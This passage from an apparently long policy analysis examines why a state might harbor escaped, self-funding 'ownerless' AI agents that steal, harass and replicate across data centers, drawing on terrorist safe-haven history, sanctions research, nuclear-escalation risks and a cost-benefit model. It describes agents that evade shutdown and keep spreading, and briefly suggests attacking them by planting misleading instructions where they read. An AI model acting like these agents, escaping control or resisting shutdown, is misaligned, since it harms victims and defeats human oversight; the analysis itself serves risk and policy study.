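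Earlier malware got past such barriers. In 2017, WannaCry infected thousands of institutions in China even though the country's filters blocked many foreign websites. Stuxnet could reach computers that were never online by copying itself onto USB drives that people carried between machines. In August 2010, Symantec stopped seeing new Stuxnet infections in Iran. It concluded that this was most likely because Iran had blocked the worm's messages to its controllers abroad, not because the worm had stopped spreading. Such a block would hide infections from outsiders without removing them.

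A national barrier would help even less against sheltered agents, because they would already be behind it. They also need a connection to other countries to harass a rival or earn money abroad to pay rent. If B kept that connection open, the agents could also use it to bring in tools and exchange information with copies elsewhere. If B closed it during a crisis, agents with their own weights would keep running, but the only machines and money within reach would be B's. Closing the connection might therefore turn the agents against domestic targets. No experiment has tested this, but it follows from their need for income and compute.

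B would do better to put the barrier around the agents, confining them to a few data centers that have their own line abroad and no connection to domestic networks. That would block the easiest route to B's other machines, the one behind the last row of the table. The agents could still come back through the global internet, as any foreign attacker could, or bribe or deceive the staff. B would also lose much of its deniability, and a rival that identified the agents' line could block it.

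Agents might not stay in such a place. If they could rent ordinary machines in B under false names, some copies probably would, and the government would again have to search commercial data centers for them. Confinement would work best in a country where few private companies own suitable processors and the state controls every connection abroad.

North Korea comes closest to that description, but most of its safety comes from having very few computers online. If it had one in 10,000 of the world's vulnerable machines, random attacks on 100,000 of them would hit about ten in North Korea. China and Russia could not get their share close to that low without disconnecting the banks, factories and government offices that depend on those machines.

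## How would the attacked states respond?

Besides the harm the agents do at home, a host state would have to deal with the governments of the people and companies the agents attack. Those governments could make private demands, impose sanctions, disrupt the host's data centers with cyber operations, or use force. States that sheltered militants have faced responses ranging from private requests to invasion, and most received little punishment.

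### The Taliban and al-Qaeda

The Taliban faced the harshest response. After taking Kabul in 1996, they let Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, stay in Afghanistan. In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa and killed 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's Afghan camps within two weeks, and its diplomats repeatedly asked the Taliban to hand over bin Laden. In October 1999, the UN Security Council also demanded that they hand him over. When the Taliban refused, the Council froze their funds abroad and banned most of their flights. It added an arms embargo in December 2000.

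Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001. President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, and they refused, asking for evidence first. The United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan on October 7. Two months later the Taliban abandoned Kandahar, their last major city.

For most of the five years they sheltered al-Qaeda, the Taliban could live with the consequences. Then the US response to a single attack, which they had not ordered, ended their rule. The US commission that investigated September 11 reported evidence that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, had opposed attacking the United States that summer. A state that harbored ownerless AI agents would run a similar risk, because attacked states would respond to the worst thing the agents did rather than to their usual behavior.

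### Hosts that paid little

Few other hosts have been punished nearly as severely as the Taliban. In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005), the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman points out that many governments, including democracies, have tolerated some terrorist activity. France let Middle Eastern groups and Basque separatists operate with impunity in the 1980s. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, raised money in Canada and the United Kingdom with little interference. Venezuela let the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, operate on its territory. None of these governments lost power because of it. Some of the attacked states were too weak to punish them, and others had reasons to stay on good terms with them.

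Byman finds that embarrassment can be surprisingly effective. After September 11, public attention humiliated the Saudi royal family, which hurried to at least appear cooperative. Byman suggests that the United States publish a list of passive sponsors, and that governments agree on common standards, as they did against money laundering. A similar standard for AI could require data centers to know who rents their processors, which would make ignorance a poor excuse. But a state harboring AI agents could easily appear cooperative, for example by publicly shutting down one data center while copies kept running in another.

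A host would gain little from guests that didn't survive long, and researchers disagree about how well shelter protects them. Carter (2012), in *A blessing or a curse?*, compared several hundred terrorist groups with and without state sponsors, distinguishing those that collapsed internally from those that a target state destroyed by force. Sponsors' resources helped groups hold together, but groups given a safe haven were more likely to be destroyed by the target. Carter argues that hosts can have reason to inform on their guests, because doing so may prevent military operations on the host's soil. He concludes that state sponsorship is a less serious problem for target states than many had thought.

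Byman's book *Deadly Connections* (2005) takes nearly the opposite view. According to a review in Middle East Quarterly, it argues that state support makes terrorists far less vulnerable to countermeasures and harder for their victims to defeat outright. Byman and Carter may be describing different kinds of support, since money and training help a group without giving its enemies a place to attack. Another possible explanation for Carter's result is that the most dangerous groups are both the ones that most need a haven and the ones their targets try hardest to destroy.

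Carter's finding would apply best to AI agents if most copies ran in one country. A host that feared bombing could then give its rival the address of every data center running them, and few copies would survive. If many copies ran elsewhere, giving up those addresses would do much less damage to the agents.

### Sanctions and how they end

If private demands and embarrassment fail, sanctions are the usual next step. Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, argue for distinguishing between types of haven. The distinction matters here because if country B, the host, lacks the skill to find the agents, it needs technical help, whereas if it is protecting them, it might respond to pressure. Country A, the victim in the earlier examples, may not know which kind of host it is dealing with. Sanctions on a government that was unable to act could also weaken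 the police and technicians who would have to remove the agents.

Restrictions on compute would be the most direct sanction. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Similar rules against B would limit how many agents it could house, but the chips already in B would keep working. If foreign customers left B's data centers, the owners would have more reason to rent to agents with nowhere else to go, so sanctions might tie B more closely to the agents.

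Sanctions give B a reason to comply only if it expects them to end once it does. Kenneth Schultz's *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (2010) analyzes a similar problem. A government under threat may promise to stop helping rebels in a neighboring country, but much of that help is secret, so the neighbor can't easily tell whether it has kept the promise. Schultz argues that this makes such agreements hard to enforce and leaves both states prone to further conflict.

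The American record also gives hosts reason to doubt that ending their support would promptly get them off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. In *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism* (2008), Byman noted that the list still included Cuba and North Korea, which had sponsored almost no terrorism in recent years. It also included Sudan, which the Bush administration elsewhere called a strong partner against terrorism. Sudan had expelled bin Laden in 1996 but stayed on the list until December 2020.

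B would have even more trouble showing that it had complied. It could not prove that it had destroyed every copy of an agent's weights, whereas Sudan could show that a man had left the country. Even after B had done everything it could, copies abroad might keep attacking A, and A might mistake those attacks for evidence that B was cheating. B would therefore have less reason to give in to sanctions than a government that could end its guests' attacks.

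### Attacks on the host's data centers

A itself could also try to disable the machines. On the day of the 2018 US midterm elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran online influence campaigns. In October 2021, the ransomware gang REvil went offline after US agencies and foreign partners reportedly broke into its servers. Russia did not visibly retaliate for either operation.

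*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will go much further against AI projects that threaten their survival. It describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which a state that bids for dominance through AI invites sabotage by its rivals, from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. The paper applies the same argument to a state that might accidentally lose control of a powerful AI, since that would endanger every other state.

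This reasoning only partly applies to a host state. Sabotage can cripple a project that depends on a few large sites, but copies of an agent's weights may survive elsewhere. Agents that steal wages also don't threaten anyone's survival, so A would be less willing to risk a serious conflict over them. If the agents were capable enough to be a general danger, the argument would apply much more strongly, and several countries would target B's data centers.

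B might find it awkward to protest against a cyber operation, because it would have to explain what the machines had been doing. However, a commercial data center has many innocent customers. If A's operation destroyed the records of a hospital in B, B would have a real grievance and a stronger public case.

A could reduce that risk by targeting the agents instead of the machines. Because agents act on the text they read, A could plant misleading instructions or worthless files where they are likely to look. It might even gain control of some of the agents. This could backfire, since tampering with an agent may make it harder to predict.

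### When a state is "unwilling or unable"

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Some governments hold that self-defense allows a state to strike a non-state group in another country without that country's consent if its government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group's attacks. The United States and several allies used this argument from 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria.

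Supporters of the doctrine point out that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense without specifying who the attacker must be. Critics, including Mexico, object that the doctrine allows force against the territory of a state that has attacked nobody. They can cite a 2004 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice described self-defense as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. The state that wants to strike also usually decides for itself whether the host has done enough to stop the attacks.

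Ownerless agents would make parts of this argument easier for A. B's refusal to act would be evidence that it was unwilling. If B instead said it lacked the means to act, that might excuse it under the duty to prevent harm, but B would also be conceding that it was "unable". B would be safer if it accepted foreign technicians, though it would then lose control over what they found.

A would find other parts of a self-defense claim harder to establish. Most governments would treat a cyber operation as an armed attack only if its effects were comparable to those of physical weapons, such as deaths in a hospital. Theft and harassment fall well short of that. Force must also be necessary for self-defense, and A would struggle to show that bombing B's data centers would end the attacks if copies of the agents would survive abroad.

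States have nonetheless used force when the law was unclear. In March 2008, Colombia bombed a FARC camp just inside Ecuador and killed a senior commander. Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations, and the Organization of American States called the raid a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty, but Ecuador and Colombia restored full relations in 2010. Nuclear weapons don't rule out strikes either. In May 2025, India bombed sites in Pakistan that it linked to militants, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Pakistan, which denied involvement in the killings, retaliated, and the two nuclear-armed countries fought for four days.

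Bombing someone over a cyberattack is much rarer. In May 2019, Israel struck a building in Gaza that it said housed hackers working for Hamas, but it was already exchanging fire with Hamas. No state is known to have bombed another country's data center solely to stop hackers. For ordinary fraud and harassment, B could reasonably expect demands, public blame and sanctions. Force would be a remote possibility unless people died.

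### From an intrusion to a nuclear crisis

Decades of cyberattacks between rivals have rarely led to serious escalation. War would harm the attacked state far more than nearly any cyberattack, and hacking is a poor way to signal resolve because the attacker usually wants to stay hidden. No government went to war even over NotPetya. Rivals have also usually had time to talk before responding.

Most of these reasons assume that a government chose to attack and can choose to stop. The table compares three paths from a cyberattack to a possible nuclear crisis.

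| What the attackers enter | Why states have usually avoided war | How ownerless agents change this |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian systems, such as banks and hospitals | There is time to talk, and the damage is small compared with a war | The attacks may continue during the talks |
| Power grids, ports and other infrastructure | A state that causes severe physical damage has probably already prepared for war, and few states want one | The damage may come when no state has prepared for war or wants one |
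| Military systems linked to nuclear command | Capable states have strong reasons to avoid them | The agents may not know what a system is connected to, or may not care |

The danger is greatest on the third path because leaders may have little time to find out what is happening. Some satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An agent that breaks into one to steal data or processor time could disrupt warnings of a missile attack. The victim might conclude that an enemy was disabling its warning systems before a first strike, and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. A Russian land-based missile would reach the United States in about 25 minutes, and the president would have to decide within that time whether to launch in response.

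American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems to be small, partly because many of these old systems have few connections to other networks. That protection may weaken as modernization adds connections and commercial software. Ownerless agents would still have to get past defenses far better than an ordinary company's. An accident of this kind therefore seems unlikely in any given year, but the risk would accumulate for a host that sheltered thousands of agents for many years.

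### Reassuring a frightened rival

A state that commands its hackers can order them to stop if a rival becomes alarmed. The rival can then see the intrusion end, which is better evidence than a promise. A state that harbors ownerless agents can't offer that evidence if the intruding agent is running somewhere else.

Suppose A discovers an intruder in its missile-warning network and traces it to B. A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is preparing an attack, and it asks B to stop the intrusion. If B commands the intruder, assume there is a 90 percent chance that B complies when it isn't preparing an attack and a 10 percent chance when it is. If the intrusion then stops, A should lower its estimate to about 1 percent. If B can't control the intruder and A knows this, A learns nothing about B's plans when the intrusion continues, and its estimate stays at 10 percent.

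B would be in the worst position if A wrongly believed that B commanded the agents. A would then see the continuing intrusion as B's refusal to stop it and raise its estimate to 50 percent. Doubts about whether the agents have a hidden owner make a denial hard to believe after a theft, and they could therefore be far more dangerous in a military crisis.

Rivals also can't count on reaching each other. Washington and Moscow expanded their crisis link in 2013 to cover cyber incidents, but the Kremlin said in 2024 that the line was not in use. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Even if B answered, it might be unable to tell A what the agents would do next.

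### Could the lack of control work as a threat?

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to think B's weakness might be useful. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state creates some risk of a disaster neither side wants and lets it continue until its rival gives in. The rival may take this danger seriously because the state never has to make the suicidal decision.

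By this logic, B could threaten A's power grid by continuing to shelter agents that might attack it on their own, without having to convince A that B would order an attack. Damage to B's own networks could make the threat more convincing by showing that B was prepared to share the risk. If A's leaders were frightened enough, they might lift sanctions or make other concessions in the hope of ending the danger.

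But in Schelling's account, the threatened state can escape the danger by giving in. A has no reason to make concessions if the risk remains afterwards. Suppose the agents create a 1 percent chance each month of a disaster that would cost A $100 billion. A's expected loss is about $1 billion a month, or $12 billion a year. If B could stop every copy, A might rationally make a concession worth nearly $12 billion for each year of safety.

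Now suppose B can stop only 700 of 1,000 copies and the rest replace them within about ten months, as in the earlier example. If the risk is proportional to the number of copies, A's expected loss falls by only about $4.4 billion in the first year, and A gets no benefit from the second year on. These figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on the size of the disaster. A larger disaster would make A more desperate to end the danger, but it wouldn't make B better at ending it. A might then prefer to spend the money on removing the agents or attacking the machines in B.

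The threat could work better before B took in any agents. B could warn that it would open its data centers to them unless A lifted sanctions, and if A agreed, B could keep its side by doing nothing. Once copies had spread beyond B's control, it could no longer offer that bargain. A government that understood Schelling's argument would have reason to threaten harboring but not to begin it, though its rivals might doubt a threat it never carried out.

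A might also leave B alone out of fear. If A believed that bombing the data centers would make the agents spread faster, it might hold back without B having to promise anything. That could protect B from force as long as A could tolerate the attacks. After a disaster, A would have less to lose by acting, and its leaders would be under pressure to remove whatever they could reach.

### Would rivals unite against a host?

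A host would be in much greater trouble if its rival's enemies also wanted the agents gone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states share an interest in keeping powerful AI away from rogue actors. They compare AI chips to uranium and want governments to track the chips, stop smuggling and use features that report a chip's location. These measures could reveal chips that a host had supplied to agents, if the countries that make and sell the chips cooperated.

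The sanctions on the Taliban show that rivals can work together against a host. The Security Council adopted the first round unanimously in 1999. The United States and Russia jointly proposed an arms embargo the following year, although China abstained. The United States had been attacked by al-Qaeda, and Russia accused the Taliban of helping separatists in Chechnya.

WannaCry is a less encouraging precedent because China, despite its losses, did not join the United States and the United Kingdom in publicly blaming North Korea, its ally. A government can tolerate an attack it considers harmful when punishing the culprit would damage a relationship it values more. A host with a powerful protector might therefore escape joint sanctions even if the agents it harbored attacked the protector too.

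The United States and China began discussing some of the relevant risks in 2026. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would seek ways to keep AI models from non-state actors, Semafor reported. An ownerless agent would extend that concern, because the model would itself be the non-state actor. In September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, a separate dialogue on AI, and a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

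In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that when President Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

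Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Chinese officials have given similar warnings recently. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne also quotes him calling for a continued American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

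None of this commits either government to act against a host. The agreement Bessent described covers operations a military launches, so it doesn't clearly apply to a state that merely leaves someone else's agents running. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the planned dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Thorbecke, who would like companies and researchers to exchange information directly, adds that an incident channel is inherently used only after an incident.

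The channel could still help in a crisis. If agents in a third country broke into an American military network, Beijing could quickly tell Washington that the agents weren't Chinese and offer evidence from its own networks. Washington might not believe the denial, but it could check the evidence before responding. The same exchange could help both governments trace the agents to their host.

Besides punishing the host, the United States, China and other countries with large data centers would need to remove the copies of the agents on their own territory at about the same time. They would probably cooperate on that scale only if the agents were attacking all of them, because a country that was spared would have little reason to help a rival.

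## When would the gains exceed the costs?

A government could decide whether to harbor ownerless agents by estimating what it would gain and lose in a year and comparing the total with its best alternative. Harboring pays if

v·r·T + R − h·T − q·C > A

The first two terms are the gains from harm to the rival and from rent. The next two are the expected costs of blowback and retaliation. The table defines the symbols and gives illustrative values for two imaginary hosts, with money in millions of dollars.

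| Symbol | Meaning | Connected host | Isolated host |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Damage the agents do worldwide in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| r | Share of the damage that falls on the rival | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v | What a dollar of damage to the rival is worth to the host | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | Yearly rent from the agents, after the host's expenses | 50 | 50 |
| h | Share of the damage that falls on the host | 0.03 | 0.001 |
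| q | Chance of serious retaliation in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | Cost of that retaliation to the host | 2,000 | 300 |
| A | Yearly net value of the best alternative | 0 | 135 |

The connected host trades with rich countries and has much of its economy online. It values the harm to its rival at 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 100 and earns 50 in rent. It expects to lose 30 to blowback and 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 to retaliation, so harboring leaves it 80 worse off.

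The isolated host expects to lose only 1 to blowback, because it has few computers online, and 30 to retaliation, because it is already under heavy sanctions and other countries have little left to take away. Harboring leaves it 119 better off. That is 199 more than the other host, with 170 of the difference coming from lower retaliation and only 29 from lower blowback.

The least certain value is v. At 0.2, the host would pay 20 cents to cost its rival a dollar. *State Support for Rebels and Interstate Bargaining* (Qiu 2022) gives a reason to think v could be substantial even though the agents don't share the host's aims. In Qiu's model, governments back foreign rebels mainly to drain a rival's budget, which weakens the rival in negotiations. For example, Iran supported the Kurdistan Democratic Party against Iraq during the Cold War, although the group was too weak to win and its success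 might have encouraged Kurdish rebels inside Iran.

But rebels force a government to spend money on fighting them, while ownerless agents would mostly rob companies and individuals. A dollar stolen from a bank doesn't reduce the army's budget by a dollar, so v is probably well below 1. The connected host would gain from harboring the agents only if v were above 0.36.

### The host's own agents as the alternative

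Suppose the isolated host could instead run agents that do half as much damage but direct 95 percent of it at the rival. They also earn the host 100 from theft after expenses. Investigators can link them to the state more easily, so the chance of retaliation doubles to 0.2. The host then gains 0.2 × 0.95 × 500 + 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 135, more than the 119 from harboring.

The connected host would lose 205 a year by harboring the same agents, because retaliation would do it so much harm. Its A is zero because its best alternative is to do neither.

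Intense hostility toward the rival would hardly change the isolated host's choice. The ownerless agents do 500 units of damage to the rival and the commanded agents do 475, so a higher v raises the value of both almost equally. Harboring would be the better choice only if v exceeded 0.84.

The inequality assumes that the host has to choose between harboring agents and running its own operations. Salehyan notes that states sometimes use rebels in place of their own armies and sometimes alongside them. A host with enough processors could likewise do both. It should then count only what harboring adds to its own operations, minus any footholds its hackers lose when the agents' stray attacks prompt victims to search their networks.

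### A small chance of a very large loss

So far the calculation includes only ordinary blowback and retaliation. If the agents also have a 1 percent chance each year of causing the host a loss of 10,000, for example by provoking an invasion or wrecking its banking system, that risk adds an expected loss of 100 a year. The isolated host's gain from harboring then falls from 119 to 19. If it also ran its own agents, the stray attacks would cancel that gain by reducing the value of its own operations by only 14 percent.

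*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a report on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks alone, describes how such a loss might happen. Escaped agents might keep destructive goals from their original military instructions, such as starting a war between two countries with attacks that appear to come from someone else. Fear of retaliation keeps governments from doing as much damage as they can, but it might not restrain the agents. According to the report, many states will probably consider a partnership with such agents too risky, because the agents could turn on their host and other countries might try to shut them down.

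Nobody can measure the 1 percent yearly risk of disaster. If the risk were 2 percent, harboring would cost the isolated host 81 a year. A host could go 20 years without a disaster and still not know whether it was gaining or losing, because the chance of such a run is 82 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent and 67 percent at 2 percent.

The host's own agents might also escape and cause a disaster. The isolated host would still prefer them unless their yearly chance of causing it a loss of 10,000 was above 1.16 percent, which is higher than the chance assumed for the ownerless agents.

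### What would change the answer?

The next table shows how the isolated host's choice depends on the assumptions. "Rare loss" means the 1 percent chance of losing 10,000, which the table includes only for harboring.

| Assumption | Harboring | Its own agents | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 119 | 135 | Its own agents |
| Rare loss included | 19 | 135 | Its own agents |
| It can't run its own agents | 119 | Unavailable | Harboring |
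| It can't run its own agents, rare loss included | 19 | Unavailable | Harboring, barely |
| Retaliation costs 600 | 89 | 75 | Harboring |
| Retaliation costs 600, rare loss included | −11 | 75 | Its own agents |
| Retaliation costs nothing more | 149 | 195 | Its own agents |

A state is most likely to gain from harboring agents it cannot command when it lacks the engineers to direct and maintain its own, because it has no better alternative. Such states are becoming rarer, since free models and ready-made attack tools have made commanded agents cheap.

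A state that has already suffered retaliation can gain from harboring when it would otherwise lose, as the connected host would if C fell from 2,000 to below 1,200. But commanded agents also become more attractive, and by a larger amount, because they are more likely to provoke retaliation. A state with nothing left to lose might therefore see little need for deniability and run the attacks itself.

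Harboring is the isolated host's best choice when it would lose between 460 and 1,490 to retaliation. Below that range, the host does better running its own agents, and above it, the host does best to neither harbor agents nor run its own. If the rare loss is included, harboring is never the best choice for a host that can run its own agents on these terms.

A ruler who plans only a few years ahead might ignore the rare loss, depending on when the risk arises. A constant yearly risk carries the same expected loss in every year in office. But suppose the risk is zero for the first three years, while the agents are few, and 2 percent a year afterwards. Harboring then yields 119 in each of the first three years and −81 in each later year. Suppose also that the host's own agents are mediocre and bring in only 60 a year.

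A ruler who expects to be gone in three years would gain more from harboring (357) than from the host's own agents (180), and so would harbor. Over ten years, harboring would lose 210 while the host's own agents would bring in 600, so a ruler planning that far ahead would not harbor. If the host's own agents were worth the original 135 a year, they would bring in 405 over three years, and even the first ruler would choose them.

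*Snakes in the Backyard* (Satpute 2026) models a similar choice, in which a government accepts future danger for present safety. A weak government must attack a domestic enemy, either with its own forces or through an armed group that may later compete for power. If its own attack fails, voters learn that it is weak, whereas the armed group's success depends on the group's own strength. In the model's main equilibrium, strong governments attack directly and weak ones use the armed group despite the danger. Because the motive comes from domestic politics, the model supports the general logic of a short horizon more than any prediction about AI agents.

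### Deniability lowers the chance of retaliation

Deniability lowers q, and so the expected cost, q·C, because a victim that isn't sure whom to blame is less likely to retaliate. If harboring agents carried the same 0.2 chance of retaliation as commanding them, the isolated host would gain 89 a year instead of 119, so deniability is worth 30 a year to it. Deniability is worth 200 a year to the connected host, but that host still loses by harboring and would gain only if q fell below 0.06.

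*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that q also depends on what other attackers do. In its model, a defender sees imperfect evidence of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, which then attack more. US officials believe that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, because North Korea was already a likely suspect. Attackers would likewise try to shift blame onto a known host of AI agents, which would raise its q.

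Historical cases suggest that q can be low. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, 2016) counts 25 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which governments threatened to sanction countries over terrorists based there, and 15 in which they imposed sanctions. Only four of the 15 produced a favorable result, and each of those also involved a threat or use of force.

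States that sponsor terrorists arguably have reason to pose as governments too weak to stop them. Other governments judge such claims by how capable the state seems. They tend to avoid punishing the weakest states, which probably can't stop the terrorists, and the strongest, which are too valuable as trading partners. Sanctions fall mostly on states in between.

For AI agents, this means that a state too weak to run its own would have two reasons to harbor agents it can't command. It has no better alternative, and others are more likely to believe it when it says it can't remove them. A state with a skilled hacking service would find it much harder to use that excuse.

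If deniability failed and q rose to 0.5, the isolated host's expected cost of retaliation would be 150, and harboring would leave it worse off by 1. Deniability is most likely to fail after a severe attack. Suppose that in 19 years out of 20 the agents only steal, with q at 0.08 and C at 300. In the other year they kill people, and q rises to 0.5 and C to 5,000. The expected cost of retaliation is then about 148 a year, almost enough to cancel the isolated host's gains even without the separate rare loss. A government that multiplied the average q by the average C would get only 54 and badly underestimate the danger.

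### Bapat's model and the missing concessions

*Understanding State Sponsorship of Militant Groups* (Bapat, 2012) formally models why states risk backing groups they may not be able to control. The model covers militants who were already fighting before they had a sponsor, so it fits AI agents that someone else released. Support may strengthen the militants so much that the sponsor loses control of them, and this danger gives the sponsor bargaining power. The danger makes talks more likely to fail, but it also makes a settlement in the sponsor's favor more likely. In Bapat's example, Pakistan's President Pervez Musharraf gained bargaining power over India because Kashmiri militants might reject a deal and punish him for making peace.

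In Bapat's model, only moderately weak states and major powers are likely to gain coercive power by sponsoring militants, and data on militant violence from 1989 to 2001 support this. Bapat distinguishes deliberate sponsors from very weak states where militants operate on their own.

In this model, the sponsor gets its reward through a settlement that disarms the militants. The sponsor's rival keeps to the settlement because the sponsor could rebuild the group and resume the violence. A state hosting ownerless agents could not promise to end the attacks completely, or threaten to resume them while denying responsibility.

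The inequality therefore has no term for concessions. Harboring would be worthwhile for the connected host only if it expected concessions worth more than 80 a year. Bapat's result shows why a state might accept losing control of human proxies, but a state harboring AI agents would not get most of that benefit.

### Why the choice is hard to reverse

A host that regretted harboring the agents could cut the power, but this would achieve less as copies spread abroad. Suppose the yearly risk of the 10,000 loss has risen to 5 percent, an expected loss of 500 a year, and is proportional to the number of copies. As in the earlier example, there are 1,000 copies, and the copies that survive a shutdown double in number every six months.

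| Copies in the host country when it cuts the power | Expected loss avoided before the population recovers |
|---|---|
| 950 | About 740 |
| 700 | About 180 |
| 100 | About 2 |

In the last case, even a small rent could be worth more to the host than a shutdown, so it might reasonably keep agents it regrets taking in.

Berkowitz (2018), in *Dangerous Delegation*, argues that states sponsor terrorists when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and uses Libya as an example of how the balance can change. Muammar Gaddafi's government supported groups such as the Irish Republican Army partly to strike at countries it couldn't fight directly. After American military reprisals and international sanctions, Libya had almost completely abandoned the policy by the last decades of Gaddafi's rule, having achieved few if any of its goals. Libya could stop paying for the attacks, but a state harboring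 self-funding AI agents would have a harder way out because the agents could continue without its support.

The host might also have little time to change course. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* warns that agents may become difficult to shut down soon after they become able to support themselves. This affects deterrence too, because Baliga and colleagues find that a defender should direct its threats at the adversaries most likely to respond to them. A host that has lost control can do little in response, so its rivals would do better to threaten it before it takes in any agents.

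### What the inequality leaves out

The calculation assumes that governments know the probabilities and respond to what actually happened. In an exercise at RAND, players acting as senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that across four runs the players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. A host could therefore face a response meant for a deliberate attack by a state, which a single value of C can't capture.

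The inequality also treats harboring as a yes-or-no choice. Paliwal and Staniland (2022), who study India's support for armed groups, argue that a sponsor's goals and fear of escalation together shape how it supports such groups. A host might likewise ignore the agents at first and supply them with machines only later. More support would probably raise T and R, but also q.

Officials within a government can also have different interests. A provincial governor who collected the 50 in rent would gain even though the connected host as a whole loses 80, and the national government might not learn of the arrangement until a foreign ministry complained.

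A host that cares only about its own position would ignore harm to third countries unless some of them retaliated too. In the connected host's case, half of the damage falls on the rival and 3 percent on the host, which leaves 470 million dollars a year for everyone else. Retaliation by third countries would raise q or C, so a host that considered only its rival's likely reaction would underestimate both.

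## Which regimes would find the trade attractive?

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026) contains the most direct published judgment on host states. In its baseline scenario, police pressure limits escaped agents to a stable nuisance, as it does cybercriminals today. States could upset this balance by protecting the agents, whose processors are in physical locations that police could otherwise raid.

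According to the report, weak states are the easiest hosts. Where corruption is endemic, an agent could buy a safe base from a local official, a militia or a criminal group without dealing with the national government. It might then undermine the local authorities and become what the report calls a "digital warlord". A strong state hostile to the agents' victims could offer much more, including military protection and smuggling networks for hardware. The report still describes such partnerships as less likely because of the risks to the host, except with pariah states like North Korea, which pays for part of its nuclear program with cybercrime.

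It also calls these scenarios "highly speculative" and sets at least three conditions for them. The agent would need diplomatic skill well beyond the ability to hack. It might have to pose as a group of people or recruit human helpers, because governments would be extremely wary of dealing with an AI system. And it would have to withstand China, Russia and the United States, which might try to take control of it instead of making a deal.

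These conditions fit an agent that approaches a government and negotiates, but a government can also harbor agents without any contact with them, by ignoring a foreign request for help. The conditions therefore seem reasonable for a state that supplies hardware but too strict for one that merely fails to act.

### Seven possible hosts

A state might be a likely host because it has little to lose, has processors to spare or can't run agents of its own. The table separates these reasons, and its ratings are rough judgments from the public record.

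| Host | Dependence on networks | Compute and power | Ability to run commanded agents | Punishment still to fear | Tolerance of groups it doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Very low | Very little of either | High | Little, except from China | None |
| Russia | High | Ample power, few advanced chips | High | Moderate | High, within limits |
| Iran | Fairly high | Power shortages, few advanced chips | Fairly high | Further military strikes | High abroad, low at home |
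| China | Very high | Second to the United States in chips, first in power | High | A great deal | Low |
| Myanmar's militias | Low | Very little of either | Low | Varies with the neighbor | High |
| Small lax-hosting jurisdictions | High | Little | Low | A great deal | High for paying customers |
| United States | Very high | The most chips | High | Little from rivals, more from allies | Mixed |

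### North Korea has a better business already

North Korea looks like an ideal host at first. Few of its computers are online, sanctions have left little trade to take away, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion unlikely. It also needs foreign money.

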